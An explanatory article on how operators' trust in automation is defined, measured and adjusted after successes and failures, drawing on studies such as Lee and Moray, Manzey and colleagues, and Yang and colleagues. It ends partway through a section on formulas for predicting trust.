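# How operators adjust their trust in automation as they use it

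## What is trust in automation, and when is it well calibrated?

Trust in automation is a person's attitude towards a machine that does part of their job for them, in particular how far they expect it to do that part well. Researchers usually call this person the operator, who may be a driver, a pilot, a plant controller or someone who takes advice from an AI system. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technology, have treated trust as a subject of its own since at least the 1980s. Their interest is practical, because complex automation sometimes fails and the operator has to judge when to step in.

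A driver on a motorway has handed the steering to an automated system and is watching a video. The car swerves into the next lane, comes back, and then drives without fault for the rest of the trip. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) staged a similar case in a driving simulator. Right after the swerve, the driver will probably trust the car less and look up at the road, but ten minutes later they may be watching the video again. Whether either reaction is sensible depends on what the car can actually do.

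### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the field, gives the most widely used definition of trust. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. So the question of trust arises only when the operator depends on the machine for something and could lose by doing so.

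Lee and See treat trust as an attitude. They draw on the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who held that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Other researchers had placed trust later in this chain. A much-cited 1995 definition by Mayer and colleagues made it a willingness to be vulnerable, which is an intention, and some researchers equated it with the act of depending on someone. Lee and See object that too many other factors affect whether an attitude leads to action. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. An overloaded operator may leave a system running without trusting it much. Lee and See therefore use a separate word, reliance, for behaviour such as leaving the system on, following its advice or not checking its work.

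In an early experiment, Bauhs and Cooke (1994) reported that information about an expert system brought users' confidence closer to the system's real reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice (recounted in Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024, *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*).

Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the machine. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, distinguish a worker's belief that a system is trustworthy from its actual trustworthiness, which is objective. Most experiments use reliability, the share of attempts in which the system does its task correctly under stated conditions, as a proxy for trustworthiness. The conditions must be stated because a car that is trustworthy on a dry motorway may not be trustworthy in roadworks.

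Misuse and disuse, terms that Parasuraman and Riley introduced in 1997, are mismatches between how much operators rely on automation and what it can do. Misuse is relying on automation where its assumptions do not hold. In Lee and See's example, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew did not intervene as the ship drifted off course for at least a day until it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers. Misuse and disuse are behaviours. The corresponding attitudes, overtrust and undertrust (Lee and See's "distrust"), make these behaviours more likely but do not guarantee them; for example, a driver who overtrusts a car may still happen to be watching the road.

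### Calibration, resolution and temporal specificity

Lee and See use several terms for how well trust matches capability, and a numerical example makes them easier to tell apart. As a simplification, suppose a driver expresses trust as the number of lane changes out of 100 that they expect the car to complete correctly.

Calibration is how closely trust matches the automation's capability. If an automated car succeeds 90 times in 100 and the driver expects 90 successes, the driver's trust is well calibrated. A driver who expects 99 overtrusts the car by 9 points, and one who expects 60 undertrusts it by 30.

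Resolution is how strongly trust changes when capability changes. Suppose a car completes 95 of 100 lane changes on dry roads and 55 of 100 in heavy rain. A driver whose trust, on the same scale, falls from 95 to 55 has perfect resolution. A second driver's trust falls only from 77 to 73, a 4-point change for a 40-point drop in capability. If rain and dry weather are equally common, the second driver's trust averages 75, which matches the car's average capability. Yet this driver undertrusts the car by 18 points on dry roads and overtrusts it by 18 in rain. Trust that is well calibrated on average can therefore be dangerously high in the conditions where the car is least capable.

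Temporal specificity is how quickly trust follows a change in capability. Suppose dirt on a camera cuts a car's capability from 90 to 50 for ten minutes, before the camera clears and capability returns to 90. One driver, whose trust starts at 90, closes half of the remaining gap between trust and capability every minute. Their trust is 70 after one minute, 60 after two, and practically 50 by the end of the fault. Another driver, who also starts at 90, closes half of the gap every ten minutes, so their trust has only fallen to 70 when the camera clears. Because they adjust slowly, they overtrust the car throughout the fault and then undertrust it by 20 points when its capability returns.

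Lee and See add functional specificity, the degree to which an operator trusts each part of a system separately. A driver whose trust is highly specific can trust a car's lane-keeping but doubt its lane changes.

These definitions are hard to apply to data because there is no agreed way to convert a trust rating into a level of reliability. A rating of 5 on a 7-point scale, for example, does not mean 71% reliability. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, acknowledge that researchers on automated driving more often judge calibration case by case than quantify it. An experiment can usually establish whether trust moved in the right direction, by how much, and how fast, which is closer to measuring resolution and temporal specificity than calibration itself. Mehrotra and colleagues also found no single definition of "appropriate trust" in the literature, and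 they note that authors confuse it with appropriate reliance.

The idea of calibration also has a difficulty, which is that it measures trust against the car's real capability, while the driver has seen only a small sample of its behaviour. Lee and See distinguish an acute failure, after which the machine is as capable as before, from a chronic one such as a software bug. Trust ought to recover after an acute failure and stay low after a chronic one, but a driver who has just seen the car swerve once cannot know which kind it was. A driver who takes ten minutes to regain trust after an acute failure is miscalibrated for those ten minutes, but may still have been reasonable.

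### The feedback loop between trust and reliance

Lee and See's model is a loop, and most later accounts of how trust changes during use build on it.

Trust in automation starts with what the automation does. How well a car that steers itself does so depends partly on surroundings such as the weather and on how carefully it has been maintained. The driver perceives some of this through the windscreen, the car's movement and the display, but may miss much of it.

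Drivers form beliefs about automation from what they perceive and what other people tell them. Lee and See sort these beliefs into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works and whether that method suits the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). People can infer one kind from another, so a driver who sees the car hold its lane through a hundred bends may conclude that its method is sound. Beliefs about purpose can come before any experience. In Muir and Moray's (1996) process-control study, operators who had read a description of the automation began with high faith in it, and its dependability and predictability became important to their trust only later. Lee and See take this as evidence that trust grows from whatever information is available and does not pass through fixed stages.

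Operators' beliefs then shape their trust, which influences whether they intend to rely on the system. Workload, perceived risk, the effort of engaging the system, and confidence in doing the job by hand also affect this intention. Some operators also switch a system on or off just to learn how it behaves. A lack of time or a wrong setting can still prevent operators from doing what they intend. Whether they rely on the system determines how much of its behaviour they see next.

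A driver who takes the wheel after the swerve and keeps it learns nothing about how well the car would have driven. Lee and See suggest that this may be why trust did not fully recover when the automation improved in a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray. How much an operator can learn without relying on automation depends on its type. An operator can watch a system that highlights possible targets without acting on any of them, but can observe an automatic pump controller only by letting it control the pump. An operator who trusts a system highly may check it less, miss some of its faults, and come to trust it even more.

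Small differences in trust can grow large in such a loop. If two operators with the same kind of pump controller each switch it on only when their trust exceeds 60, one who begins at 62 might use it, see it work, and climb to 80, while one who begins at 58 stays with manual control and has no reason to change. Lee and See propose such a process to explain why trust varies so much between people, and why some operators settle into fully automatic control and others into fully manual. They also warn that when trust lags behind capability, reliance becomes unstable, as with a delay in any control loop.

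Several authors want to amend the model. Ebinger and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify how long a fall in trust lasts or when recovery begins, and they propose adding a step in which the driver compares the car's behaviour with a mental model of it. On this view, trust falls at once because the swerve contradicts the mental model, and returns slowly because the driver has to rebuild that model. Walker and colleagues think the loop neglects the driver's sense of being able to regain control. This seems a real gap, since a driver who feels sure of catching the next swerve might rely on the car at a level of trust that would make a less confident driver switch it off. Lucas and colleagues observe that Lee and See had in mind machines with limited intelligence and no social behaviour, and that newer systems that converse with workers may require broader grounds for trust. All these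 amendments keep the loop and add to what happens inside one of its steps.

### What the operator brings and what the operator learns

Lee and See's loop includes little about the trust an operator starts with. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a later review also titled *Trust in automation*, filled much of that gap. They included only experiments published between January 2002 and June 2013 in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal and the researchers related trust, or behaviour that reflects trust, to another variable. They organised the resulting 127 studies, from 101 papers, into a model with three layers.

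Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. It varies with culture, age, gender and personality, and changes little from day to day. Situational trust depends on external circumstances, such as task difficulty, workload and risk, and on internal ones, such as the operator's mood, self-confidence and expertise. Learned trust is based on what the operator knows about the system. It has an initial part, formed before use from reputation or experience with similar products, and a dynamic part that changes during use. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (2024) applies the model to programmers working with AI coding assistants. It describes the dynamic part as a cycle very like Lee and See's, in which the assistant's performance changes learned trust, learned trust changes reliance, and reliance changes the performance that the programmer sees next.

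Dynamic learned trust is the layer of trust that changes as an operator uses the system, for example when an automated car swerves. According to Hoff and Bashir, it depends on the system's reliability and predictability, its usefulness, and the timing, type and difficulty of its errors. Two systems with the same error rate can differ on all the other factors, so operators may trust them differently.

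Predictability is how well the operator can foresee what the system will do and where it will fail. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017) reports that in Muir's pump experiments, operators could come to trust an unreliable system if it was consistent. *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles* cites Hoff and Bashir's view that an early failure harms trust more than a later one, though newer experiments have produced conflicting results. Type of error includes whether the system gave a false alarm or missed an event. A mistake does particular damage to trust when the operator finds the task easy. *Learning From the Slips of Others* attributes this to salience, since people readily notice a machine getting wrong what they could easily have done themselves. By this reasoning, a swerve on an empty, straight road should reduce trust more than a swerve in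 a snowstorm.

The boundaries between the layers are not sharp. Walker and colleagues, several of whom have used versions of the model, complain that it does not clearly separate situational from learned trust and that researchers use the terms interchangeably. For example, if a car swerves in heavy rain and the driver's trust falls, the driver may have learned that this car swerves, or may simply trust it less in rain, and a single trust rating cannot distinguish the two. Walker and colleagues prefer to divide trust into expectations, which the driver has before using the system, and calibration, which covers everything that follows from using it. This division is probably more workable for studying how trust changes from one event to the next, because an experimenter can at least observe when use begins.

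### Measuring trust during use

Trust is not directly observable, so every finding about it depends on some indirect measure.

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask. Ebinger and colleagues asked drivers over the simulator's intercom how much they trusted the system at that moment, and the drivers answered aloud with a number from 1 to 7. They were asked eight times in a drive of about fifteen minutes, with ratings timed 10 and 90 seconds after events. Repeated ratings can show a fall and a recovery in trust that a questionnaire at the end of the drive would not separate. However, they don't explain why trust changed, and a single number is a coarse measure. Having to give ratings at regular intervals may also make people start looking for something to rate.

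A still lighter method is to ask people only whether their trust has gone up or down. Desai and colleagues had people controlling a robot report changes in trust at regular intervals during the task, and a researcher can add such reports into a running score. But if every report counts as one step, the score doesn't show how much trust changed, so a near-collision and a clumsy turn lower it equally.

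Dekarske, Bales and colleagues (2024), in *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, let operators choose when to rate their trust, hoping that the timing of a rating would point to its cause. Their 65 participants directed a robot arm that placed coloured blocks on a rack in a simulated space station, and could move an on-screen trust slider whenever they liked. One of the robot's two control programs placed every block correctly and the other got half of them wrong. The level of trust and the robot's success had little influence on when people moved the slider. Progress through the task mattered more, and the main cue was the completed placement of a block. The slider's timing is therefore an uncertain guide to when trust changed.

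Researchers can instead watch what operators do. Ebinger and colleagues counted how often drivers switched the automation off, and used eye-tracking glasses to record how much of the time they looked at the video and how much at the road. In *Bimodal Trust*, Kamaraj, Lee and colleagues let drivers press the accelerator or brake to signal that the car was going too slowly or too fast. The pedals had no effect on the car, so drivers could express disagreement without changing the behaviour they were judging.

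Measures of this kind need no introspection and hardly interrupt the task, but they record reliance, which is also subject to all the other influences that Lee and See list. The evidence on how well they track trust is mixed. Ebinger and colleagues cite several driving studies in which people who reported more trust watched the road less, and others that found no such relation. In their own experiment, reported trust took longer to recover than to fall, but monitoring of the road showed no such lag. The researchers could not tell whether the attitude and the behaviour really differ or whether gaze adjusts less gradually.

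*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes a more exact behavioural method for systems that sort cases into two kinds, such as an alarm or a defect detector. An inspector using a defect detector has some threshold for how bad a part must look before they reject it. If the threshold is the same whether or not the system has flagged the part, the inspector is ignoring the system. The further apart the thresholds are with and without a flag, the more weight the inspector gives to the flag. Researchers can compare this weight with the one that would give the best results, so they have a numerical standard for over- and under-reliance, which is unusual. The standard applies to how the inspector uses the flag, and their attitude to the system has to be inferred from that use.

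### Measuring trust afterwards

Questionnaires given after a session can cover more than one aspect of trust. The most cited in automation research is the scale that Jian and colleagues published in 2000, in which operators rate how much they agree with twelve statements about a system, some of them negative. Researchers can repeat it across sessions. Walker and colleagues describe a study by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 drivers new to adaptive cruise control drove the same route ten times over two months. Their scores on the Jian scale rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. With one score per drive, researchers can see this trend but not what happened at a particular point in a drive, such as a bend.

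Jin, Xiao and Hyde (2026), in *Remotely seeing is believing*, note that the scale also does not separate dispositional, situational and learned trust, so a low score might reflect a wary person or a bad machine. Researchers also disagree about why answers to the negative statements tend to cluster separately from answers to the positive ones. Some take this as a sign that distrust is a separate attitude, while Walker and colleagues lean towards the explanation that people respond differently to negative wording.

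Muir and Moray used both subjective ratings of trust and the proportion of time operators left the pump under automatic control. Using both is sensible because each measure can miss something the other catches. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* describes a study of pilots by Wickens and colleagues in which the system's reliability affected the results of the experiment but had no measurable effect on the trust the pilots reported.

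Researchers disagree about how best to measure trust. Walker and colleagues accept a single-question rating only when there is no alternative. Ebinger and colleagues argue that several such ratings during a drive represent trust better than a scale filled in from memory. They are surely right when the question is how trust changes after a swerve, because a questionnaire at the end depends on what the driver remembers best, which may be whatever happened last. But repeated ratings can mislead too. Two earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about whether early or late failures do more harm. One used a questionnaire after the session, and the other added up the changes in trust reported during it. Ebinger and colleagues suspect that the sum is unreliable too, since a session that ends soon after a late failure leaves too few ratings to record the full fall and recovery.

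## How far does trust move after each success or failure?

When operators rate their trust after every trial of a task, the trust adjustment for a trial is the change from the previous rating. In most experiments, trust rises after the automation succeeds and falls after it fails. In most, one failure also lowers trust by more than one success raises it, which researchers call negativity bias. Estimates of how many successes make up for one failure range from about three to about twenty.

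### Faults in a simulated pasteurisation plant

Much of this research builds on an experiment by Lee and Moray (1992), who had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could set each of the plant's two pumps and its heater to automatic or manual control. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a 10-point scale after every trial. On trials 26 and 40, the researchers introduced a fault that made a pump respond inaccurately. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) report in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* that trust rose slightly while the pump was reliable and fell a long way after both faults.

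Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a doctoral thesis on a simulated plant of this kind, found that faults affected trust over several trials, whether the faults were transient or continuous. Lewis, Sycara and Walker (2018), summarizing Lee and Moray's results in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, report that under a continuing fault trust reached its lowest point only after six trials, then gradually recovered even though the fault was still there. Large faults lowered trust and slowed its recovery, but small ones had very little effect.

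Trust recovered during a continuing fault, which is surprising because Lee and See argue that trust should stay low after a chronic failure. It may have recovered because operators had learned what the faulty pump would do and could allow for it. If a failure keeps lowering trust for several trials, the first rating after it may understate how much trust the operator eventually loses.

Faults had relatively small effects on trust when Jieun Lee (2020) repeated Muir and Moray's pump study with a newly programmed pasteuriser. Trust again rose with use and recovered after faults.

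### Two feedback loops

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, use two feedback loops to explain why trust rises slowly and falls sharply. In the positive loop, each piece of correct advice raises the operator's trust a little, so the operator puts less effort into checking the next. If the system is reliable, skipping a check usually does no harm, so the operator checks even less. In the negative loop, a failure lowers trust and makes the operator check more. Manzey and colleagues expected the negative loop to be much stronger.

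They tested this with 88 engineering students who supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid named the fault and, if the student agreed, carried out the repair. Students could first check the diagnosis by opening displays of tank levels, flows and other readings. To follow trust over time, the researchers compared two groups over four half-hour blocks, in which the aid made 20 correct diagnoses. One group saw the aid's first wrong diagnosis at the very end, while the other saw one at the start and another at the end.

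In the group with no early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks. The single wrong diagnosis at the end then pushed it slightly below its starting level. In the other group, trust dropped after the early failure and was still low five correct diagnoses later. It recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the level of the first group. Manzey and colleagues conclude that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one.

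This figure is approximate because students rated their trust five times, with about five diagnoses between ratings. The first rating after the early failure came at the end of the first block, so nobody recorded how far trust had fallen immediately after it.

The early failure also made students check the aid more thoroughly, and this effect lasted throughout the session, even as trust recovered. Students who had seen the aid fail opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify its later correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of the 44 students who had seen an earlier failure accepted it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. These counts include two further groups that worked for only one block.

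However, students did not always take in the readings they opened. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened everything they needed to reject it, but 4 of those 5 could not correctly recall what they had seen.

In Ebinger and colleagues' driving simulator, by contrast, monitoring recovered sooner than trust. The difference may arise because drivers had to stop watching the video to watch the road, whereas checking one more reading was part of the students' job.

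### The size of each step

Failures were rare in both the pasteuriser and the life-support experiments, which might be why each one hurt trust so much. Yang, Schemanske and Searle tested this by making failures common and measuring trust after every one.

Their 75 participants, mostly young adults, did a memory task. They looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of the 40 trials that followed, they saw two pictures and chose the one they recognised. An automated aid then recommended the left or the right picture, and they made a final choice. They then learned whether this choice was correct and, because there were only two pictures, could tell whether their first choice and the aid's advice had been correct too. After this feedback, they rated their trust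 in the aid on a slider, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how often it failed. The table gives the average trust adjustment for each combination of first choice, advice and final choice.

| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust (points out of 100) |
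|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | Correct | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Correct | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Correct | Correct | Correct | +1.2 |
| Correct | Wrong | Correct | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Correct | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Two combinations are missing. In both, the aid agreed with the participant's first choice and the participant then switched to the other picture. Hardly anyone did this, so Yang and colleagues left these trials out.

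To test for negativity bias, researchers compared trials that differed only in whether the advice was correct. When both of the participant's choices were wrong, incorrect advice lowered trust by 4.2 points and correct advice raised it by 1.6. When both choices were right, incorrect advice lowered trust by 3.7 points and correct advice raised it by 1.2. A failure therefore moved trust about three times as far as a success. This bias doesn't depend on failures being rare, since the least reliable aid failed in 12 of 40 trials.

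People's reactions varied much more after failures than after successes. The standard deviations were above 4 points after wrong advice and below 2 after correct advice, so an average drop of 4 or 5 points includes people who hardly reacted and others who lost a lot of trust.

Three successes per failure is far below the 20 that Manzey and colleagues reported. The tasks were very different, which probably accounts for much of the gap. A wrong diagnosis of a life-support fault is more serious than a wrong guess about a picture, and the students encountered it after two days of training had led them to trust the aid highly. The methods also differed. Yang and colleagues measured the change in trust in one trial, while Manzey and colleagues looked at how long trust took to return, which includes any effect that carried over into later trials.

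The aid's reliability had no significant effect on how much trust changed after each success or failure, but it did affect the final level of trust. After the last trial, average trust was 56.6 with the 70% reliable aid, 73.8 with the 80% aid and 81.6 with the 90% aid. Yang and colleagues infer that people trusted the less reliable aids less because those aids failed more often, not because each failure lowered trust more.

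The size of these differences depends on how trust is measured. Participants filled in an adapted version of the Jian questionnaire after the session, and the three groups scored 50.6, 54.1 and 64.9. The 70% and 80% groups were 17 points apart on the slider but less than 4 points apart on the questionnaire.

### Outcome bias and the contrast effect

Trust adjustments also varied between trials in which the aid performed equally well. Yang and colleagues explain this with two biases that psychologists had already found in other kinds of judgement.

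Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome, even when the outcome depended partly on something else. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with two imaginary patients. A clinical decision system wrongly rates both as having a very low risk of colon cancer. Mark asks for a colonoscopy anyway, and his doctors find and remove growths. Brian cannot afford one and develops cancer. The system made the same mistake both times, but Brian will probably lose more trust in it.

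In the memory task, when the aid advised participants against a correct first choice, their trust fell by 5.0 points if their final answer was wrong and by 3.7 points if it was right. The difference was statistically significant but modest.

Yang and colleagues also expected correct advice to raise trust more when the final choice was right, but the increases of 1.9 and 1.6 points did not differ significantly. They suggest that a self-serving bias may have cancelled the effect. People tend to credit themselves for success, so participants whom the aid had saved from a wrong choice may have given it too little credit.

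The positive result also calls for some caution, because the larger drop in trust after a bad outcome might partly reflect the participant's state of mind before it. The researchers could control the advice, but whether a trial ended well depended on whether the participant followed it. Participants probably followed wrong advice more often when they were unsure of their own memory or trusted the aid more at that moment, and high trust has more room to drop.

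In the contrast effect, a person's judgement of one thing shifts because of something else they have just seen or see at the same time. Here, operators compare the aid's performance with their own. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when the participant had first chosen wrongly and by 1.2 when they had already chosen correctly, a clearly significant difference. Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when the participant's first choice had been correct and by 4.2 when it had been wrong, but this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07).

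Yang and colleagues regard both effects as irrational. This seems right for outcome bias, at least if the larger drop really comes from the outcome. The contrast effect is harder to judge, because an operator who adjusts their trust for difficulty would show it without making any mistake. Participants will have been right more often on easy pictures than on hard ones, so the pictures they got wrong were probably difficult. An aid that succeeds where a person failed has therefore given better evidence of its ability than one that succeeds where the person did too. Similarly, an error on a picture that the participant recognised at once suggests a weaker aid than an error on a picture that would fool anyone.

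Earlier research often treated trust in automation and self-confidence as independent, and predicted that operators would use automation when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in doing the task by hand. But if, as the contrast effect suggests, operators' own ability changes how much trust they gain from each success, trust and self-confidence probably influence each other. A skilled operator might gain less trust than a novice from the same run of good advice, and lose more from the same errors.

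### How reliable must a system be for trust to rise?

Because a failure moves trust further than a success, a system that is right more than half the time can still lose trust. The averages in the table give a rough estimate of the success rate at which gains and losses in trust balance.

If every success raises trust by 1.5 points and every failure lowers it by 4.3, gains and losses balance when the aid is right about 74% of the time, or 4.3 ÷ (1.5 + 4.3). Over 40 trials, an aid that is right 70% of the time has 28 successes, which add 42 points, and 12 failures, which remove 51.6, for a net loss of 9.6. An aid that is right 80% of the time has 32 successes, which add 48 points, and 8 failures, which remove 34.4, for a net gain of 13.6.

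The 74% is a rough estimate, because the averages above weight every combination in the table equally, although some were surely more common than others. If most successes came when the participant had already chosen correctly, the typical gain would be closer to 1.2 points, and the turning point would be 78%. The most favourable pair of figures in the table (+1.9 and −3.7) gives a turning point of 66%, and the least favourable (+1.2 and −5.0) gives 81%.

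Fixed steps also exaggerate the effect of reliability. Raising reliability by ten percentage points turns 4 of the 40 trials from failures into successes, and each adds 5.8 points, so final trust should rise by about 23 points. The observed difference was 17 points between the 70% and 80% aids, which is fairly close, but only 8 points between the 80% and 90% aids. One reason must be that the scale stops at 100, so people who already trust an aid highly cannot raise their rating by much.

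Other experiments found a turning point in the same region. *User Trust Dynamics* (Yu, Conway and colleagues, 2017) found that trust declined over 30 trials with a 70% accurate system but not with an 80% accurate one. Based on a further experiment, Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues suggest that trust increases above 70% accuracy and decreases below it.

In a 2007 meta-analysis, Wickens and Dixon estimated that automation improves people's performance when it is more than about 70% reliable and may harm it below that. Yang and colleagues chose their three reliability levels with this threshold in mind.

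The two thresholds are probably close only by coincidence, because they measure different things. Wickens and Dixon's threshold concerns whether people do the task better with the automation, which should depend partly on how well they do it without. The turning point for trust depends on how strongly people react to successes and failures. Suppose an operator who is right 60% of the time alone has an aid that is right 72% of the time. Following the aid would improve the operator's results, but with the steps above, their trust in it would slowly fall. An operator who is right 95% of the time alone would do worse by always following an aid that is right 80% of the time, yet their trust in it would rise.

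### Steps shrink with experience

The arithmetic so far assumes that the tenth failure lowers trust as much as the first. Yu, Conway and colleagues tested this assumption. Their 21 participants inspected drinking glasses in a simulated factory, where a warning light came on when an automatic monitor judged a glass faulty. Participants could not see the glass before deciding whether to pass it or examine it, so they had only the light to guide them. After each decision they learned the glass's true condition and rated their trust in the monitor from 1 to 7.

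Each participant used four monitors, with 30 trials per monitor. The first was always perfect, and the other three were 90%, 80% and 70% accurate, in random order. The researchers rescaled each person's ratings so that their lowest was 0 and their highest was 1.

Yu and colleagues' results also showed a negativity bias. A single failure lowered trust by 0.17 on average, two in a row by 0.32 and three in a row by 0.58. Four successes in a row raised it by about 0.20, and a fifth added almost nothing. Yu and colleagues conclude that trust falls faster with each further failure, but their averages support this only for the third failure, since the second lowered trust by 0.15, slightly less than the first. Runs of three failures were rare, so the figure for the third is based on few cases.

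The more trials participants had completed with a monitor, the less a failure lowered their trust in it, which Yu and colleagues call the inertia of trust. The effect of a success on trust grew over roughly the first nine trials, was largest between about the tenth and the eighteenth, and then declined. The decline was statistically significant, but the early growth was not, so the evidence for a separate learning phase at the start is weak. Trust in the 80% and 90% monitors settled after 20 to 25 trials, and trust in the 70% monitor after about 26.

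By the end, average trust in the four monitors almost perfectly matched their accuracy. This shows that participants could tell the monitors apart, but not that their trust was calibrated, because a rescaled rating has no fixed meaning as a percentage. Starting everyone with a perfect monitor may also have made the others look worse.

An operator who simply kept count of successes and failures would show both negativity bias and smaller changes in trust as experience accumulates. Suppose their trust is the percentage of advice that has been correct so far. After 16 successes in 20 trials, their trust is 80. One more success raises it to 81, while a failure lowers it to 76.2, about four times as far. After 80 successes in 100 trials, trust is again 80, but a success now adds only 0.2 points and a failure removes only 0.8. A failure changes trust more than a success because it differs more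 from what the operator expects, and each new trial changes trust less because it is averaged with more past trials.

So negativity bias alone does not show that people overreact to failures. But the results of Yang and colleagues suggest that people do not simply count successes and failures. If they did, a success should raise trust about three times as much with a 70% reliable aid as with a 90% reliable one, because it is less expected. Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of these changes, although with 75 people divided among three aids, they could have missed a moderate effect. With a simple count, the changes would also not depend on whether the operator's own choice had been right. The next section covers how well more elaborate formulas predict trust.

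Inertia keeps trust steady when a system's reliability is constant, but it should also make trust slow to follow a change. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues tested how trust responds when reliability changes over 300 trials. Participants had to identify the dominant colour in a display, with a recommendation from an automated aid. For one group the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50%, and for another it rose from 50% to 100%. Trust started high in the first group and declined as the aid got worse. It also declined in the second group, even though the aid was getting better.

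*Most people don't trust automation*, the research team's account of the experiment, describes this as unexpected. The team had thought automation could usually maintain some trust above 70% reliability, but participants did not regain any when the aid passed that level. The result also contradicts the arithmetic with fixed steps. If reliability rose evenly, it would have passed 74% about halfway through the session, and trust should have climbed from then on.

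Shrinking steps can explain why trust might recover slowly, but not why it would keep falling. The contrast effect may be part of the reason, if participants got better at judging the colours themselves and gave the aid less credit for being right. They may also have stopped paying attention to the aid, which had been no better than chance at the start, and so had little opportunity to notice that it had improved.

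## Can changes in trust be predicted with a formula?

Formulas can predict most people's trust ratings fairly well in a short, repetitive task, as long as the system's reliability stays the same. In one comparison of three formulas, the most accurate was typically wrong by about 7 points out of 100, although it used a new rating from each person every ten trials. There is little evidence yet on how well any of them work over months of real use.

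### Trust that carries over from trial to trial

Lee and Moray fitted a formula to the trust ratings from their pasteurisation plant. As Yang and colleagues describe it, trust on each trial depends on trust on the trial before, the plant's output, and whether a pump fault occurred. A simplified version is:

trust now = a × previous trust + b × output − c × fault

Here "fault" is 1 if there is a fault and 0 otherwise, and researchers estimate a, b and c from people's ratings. Because faults have their own term, a fault lowers trust even when the operator keeps output up.

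The first term produces inertia, so trust recovers gradually after a fault. As a made-up example, suppose trust is rated on a 10-point scale, a is 0.6, normal output adds 3.2 points and a fault subtracts 2. While the plant runs well, trust stays at 8, because 0.6 × 8 + 3.2 = 8. A fault on one trial lowers it to 6. Over the next three trials it climbs to 6.8, 7.3 and 7.6, closing 40% of the remaining gap each time.

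If the fault continues, trust falls to 6, then 4.8, then 4.1, and reaches 3.2 by the sixth trial, close to its lowest possible value of 3. The formula can therefore reproduce the slow decline that Lee and Moray observed during a continuing fault. It can also reproduce the recovery that followed, if operators learned to work around the fault and output rose again.

Lee predicted reliance with a related model that combined trust, self-confidence and the biases of individual operators. It accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the plant's three automatic controllers. Some of this fit must come from the individual biases, which describe lasting differences between operators rather than changes in their trust. The model also described operators' behaviour in another experiment with different faults, which is better evidence for it than a close fit to one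 set of data.

Formulas like Lee and Moray's are linear, so a fault lowers trust by the same amount on the fiftieth trial as on the fifth. In Yu and colleagues' experiment with the glass inspectors, failures had less effect as people gained experience, which suggests that this is wrong. A linear formula can also predict trust values outside the scale, which researchers then have to replace with the nearest limit.

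### A weighted count of successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a formula that avoids both problems. It extends the simple count of successes and failures from the previous section. The operator starts with two totals, alpha for good experience and beta for bad. Each success adds an amount w_s to alpha, and each failure adds w_f to beta. Predicted trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, is:

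trust = alpha ÷ (alpha + beta)

If both totals started at zero and both weights were 1, trust would equal the share of successes so far. The starting totals account for the trust people have before the first trial, and the separate weights let a failure count for more than a success.

Suppose an operator starts with alpha = 7 and beta = 3, and w_s = 1 and w_f = 3. Trust starts at 7 ÷ 10, or 0.70. Ten successes raise alpha to 17, so trust rises to 17 ÷ 20, or 0.85. One failure then raises beta to 6, and trust drops to 17 ÷ 23, or about 0.74. The operator would need to see 17 more successes for trust to return to 0.85.

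Undoing the failure takes 17 successes rather than 3 because the operator's trust was already high. In this model, the number of successes needed to undo a failure is (w_f ÷ w_s) × trust ÷ (1 − trust). With the same weights, 3 successes would be enough at a trust of 0.50, but 7 would be needed at 0.70. This may partly explain why the students in Manzey and colleagues' study, who had come to trust their aid highly, needed about 20 successes to offset a failure.

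As with a simple count, each new outcome changes trust less as experience accumulates, and a failure changes high trust more than a success does, even if the two weights are equal. When trust is 0.75, a failure changes it about three times as much as a success, so the three-to-one ratio that Yang and colleagues measured does not necessarily mean that w_f is larger than w_s.

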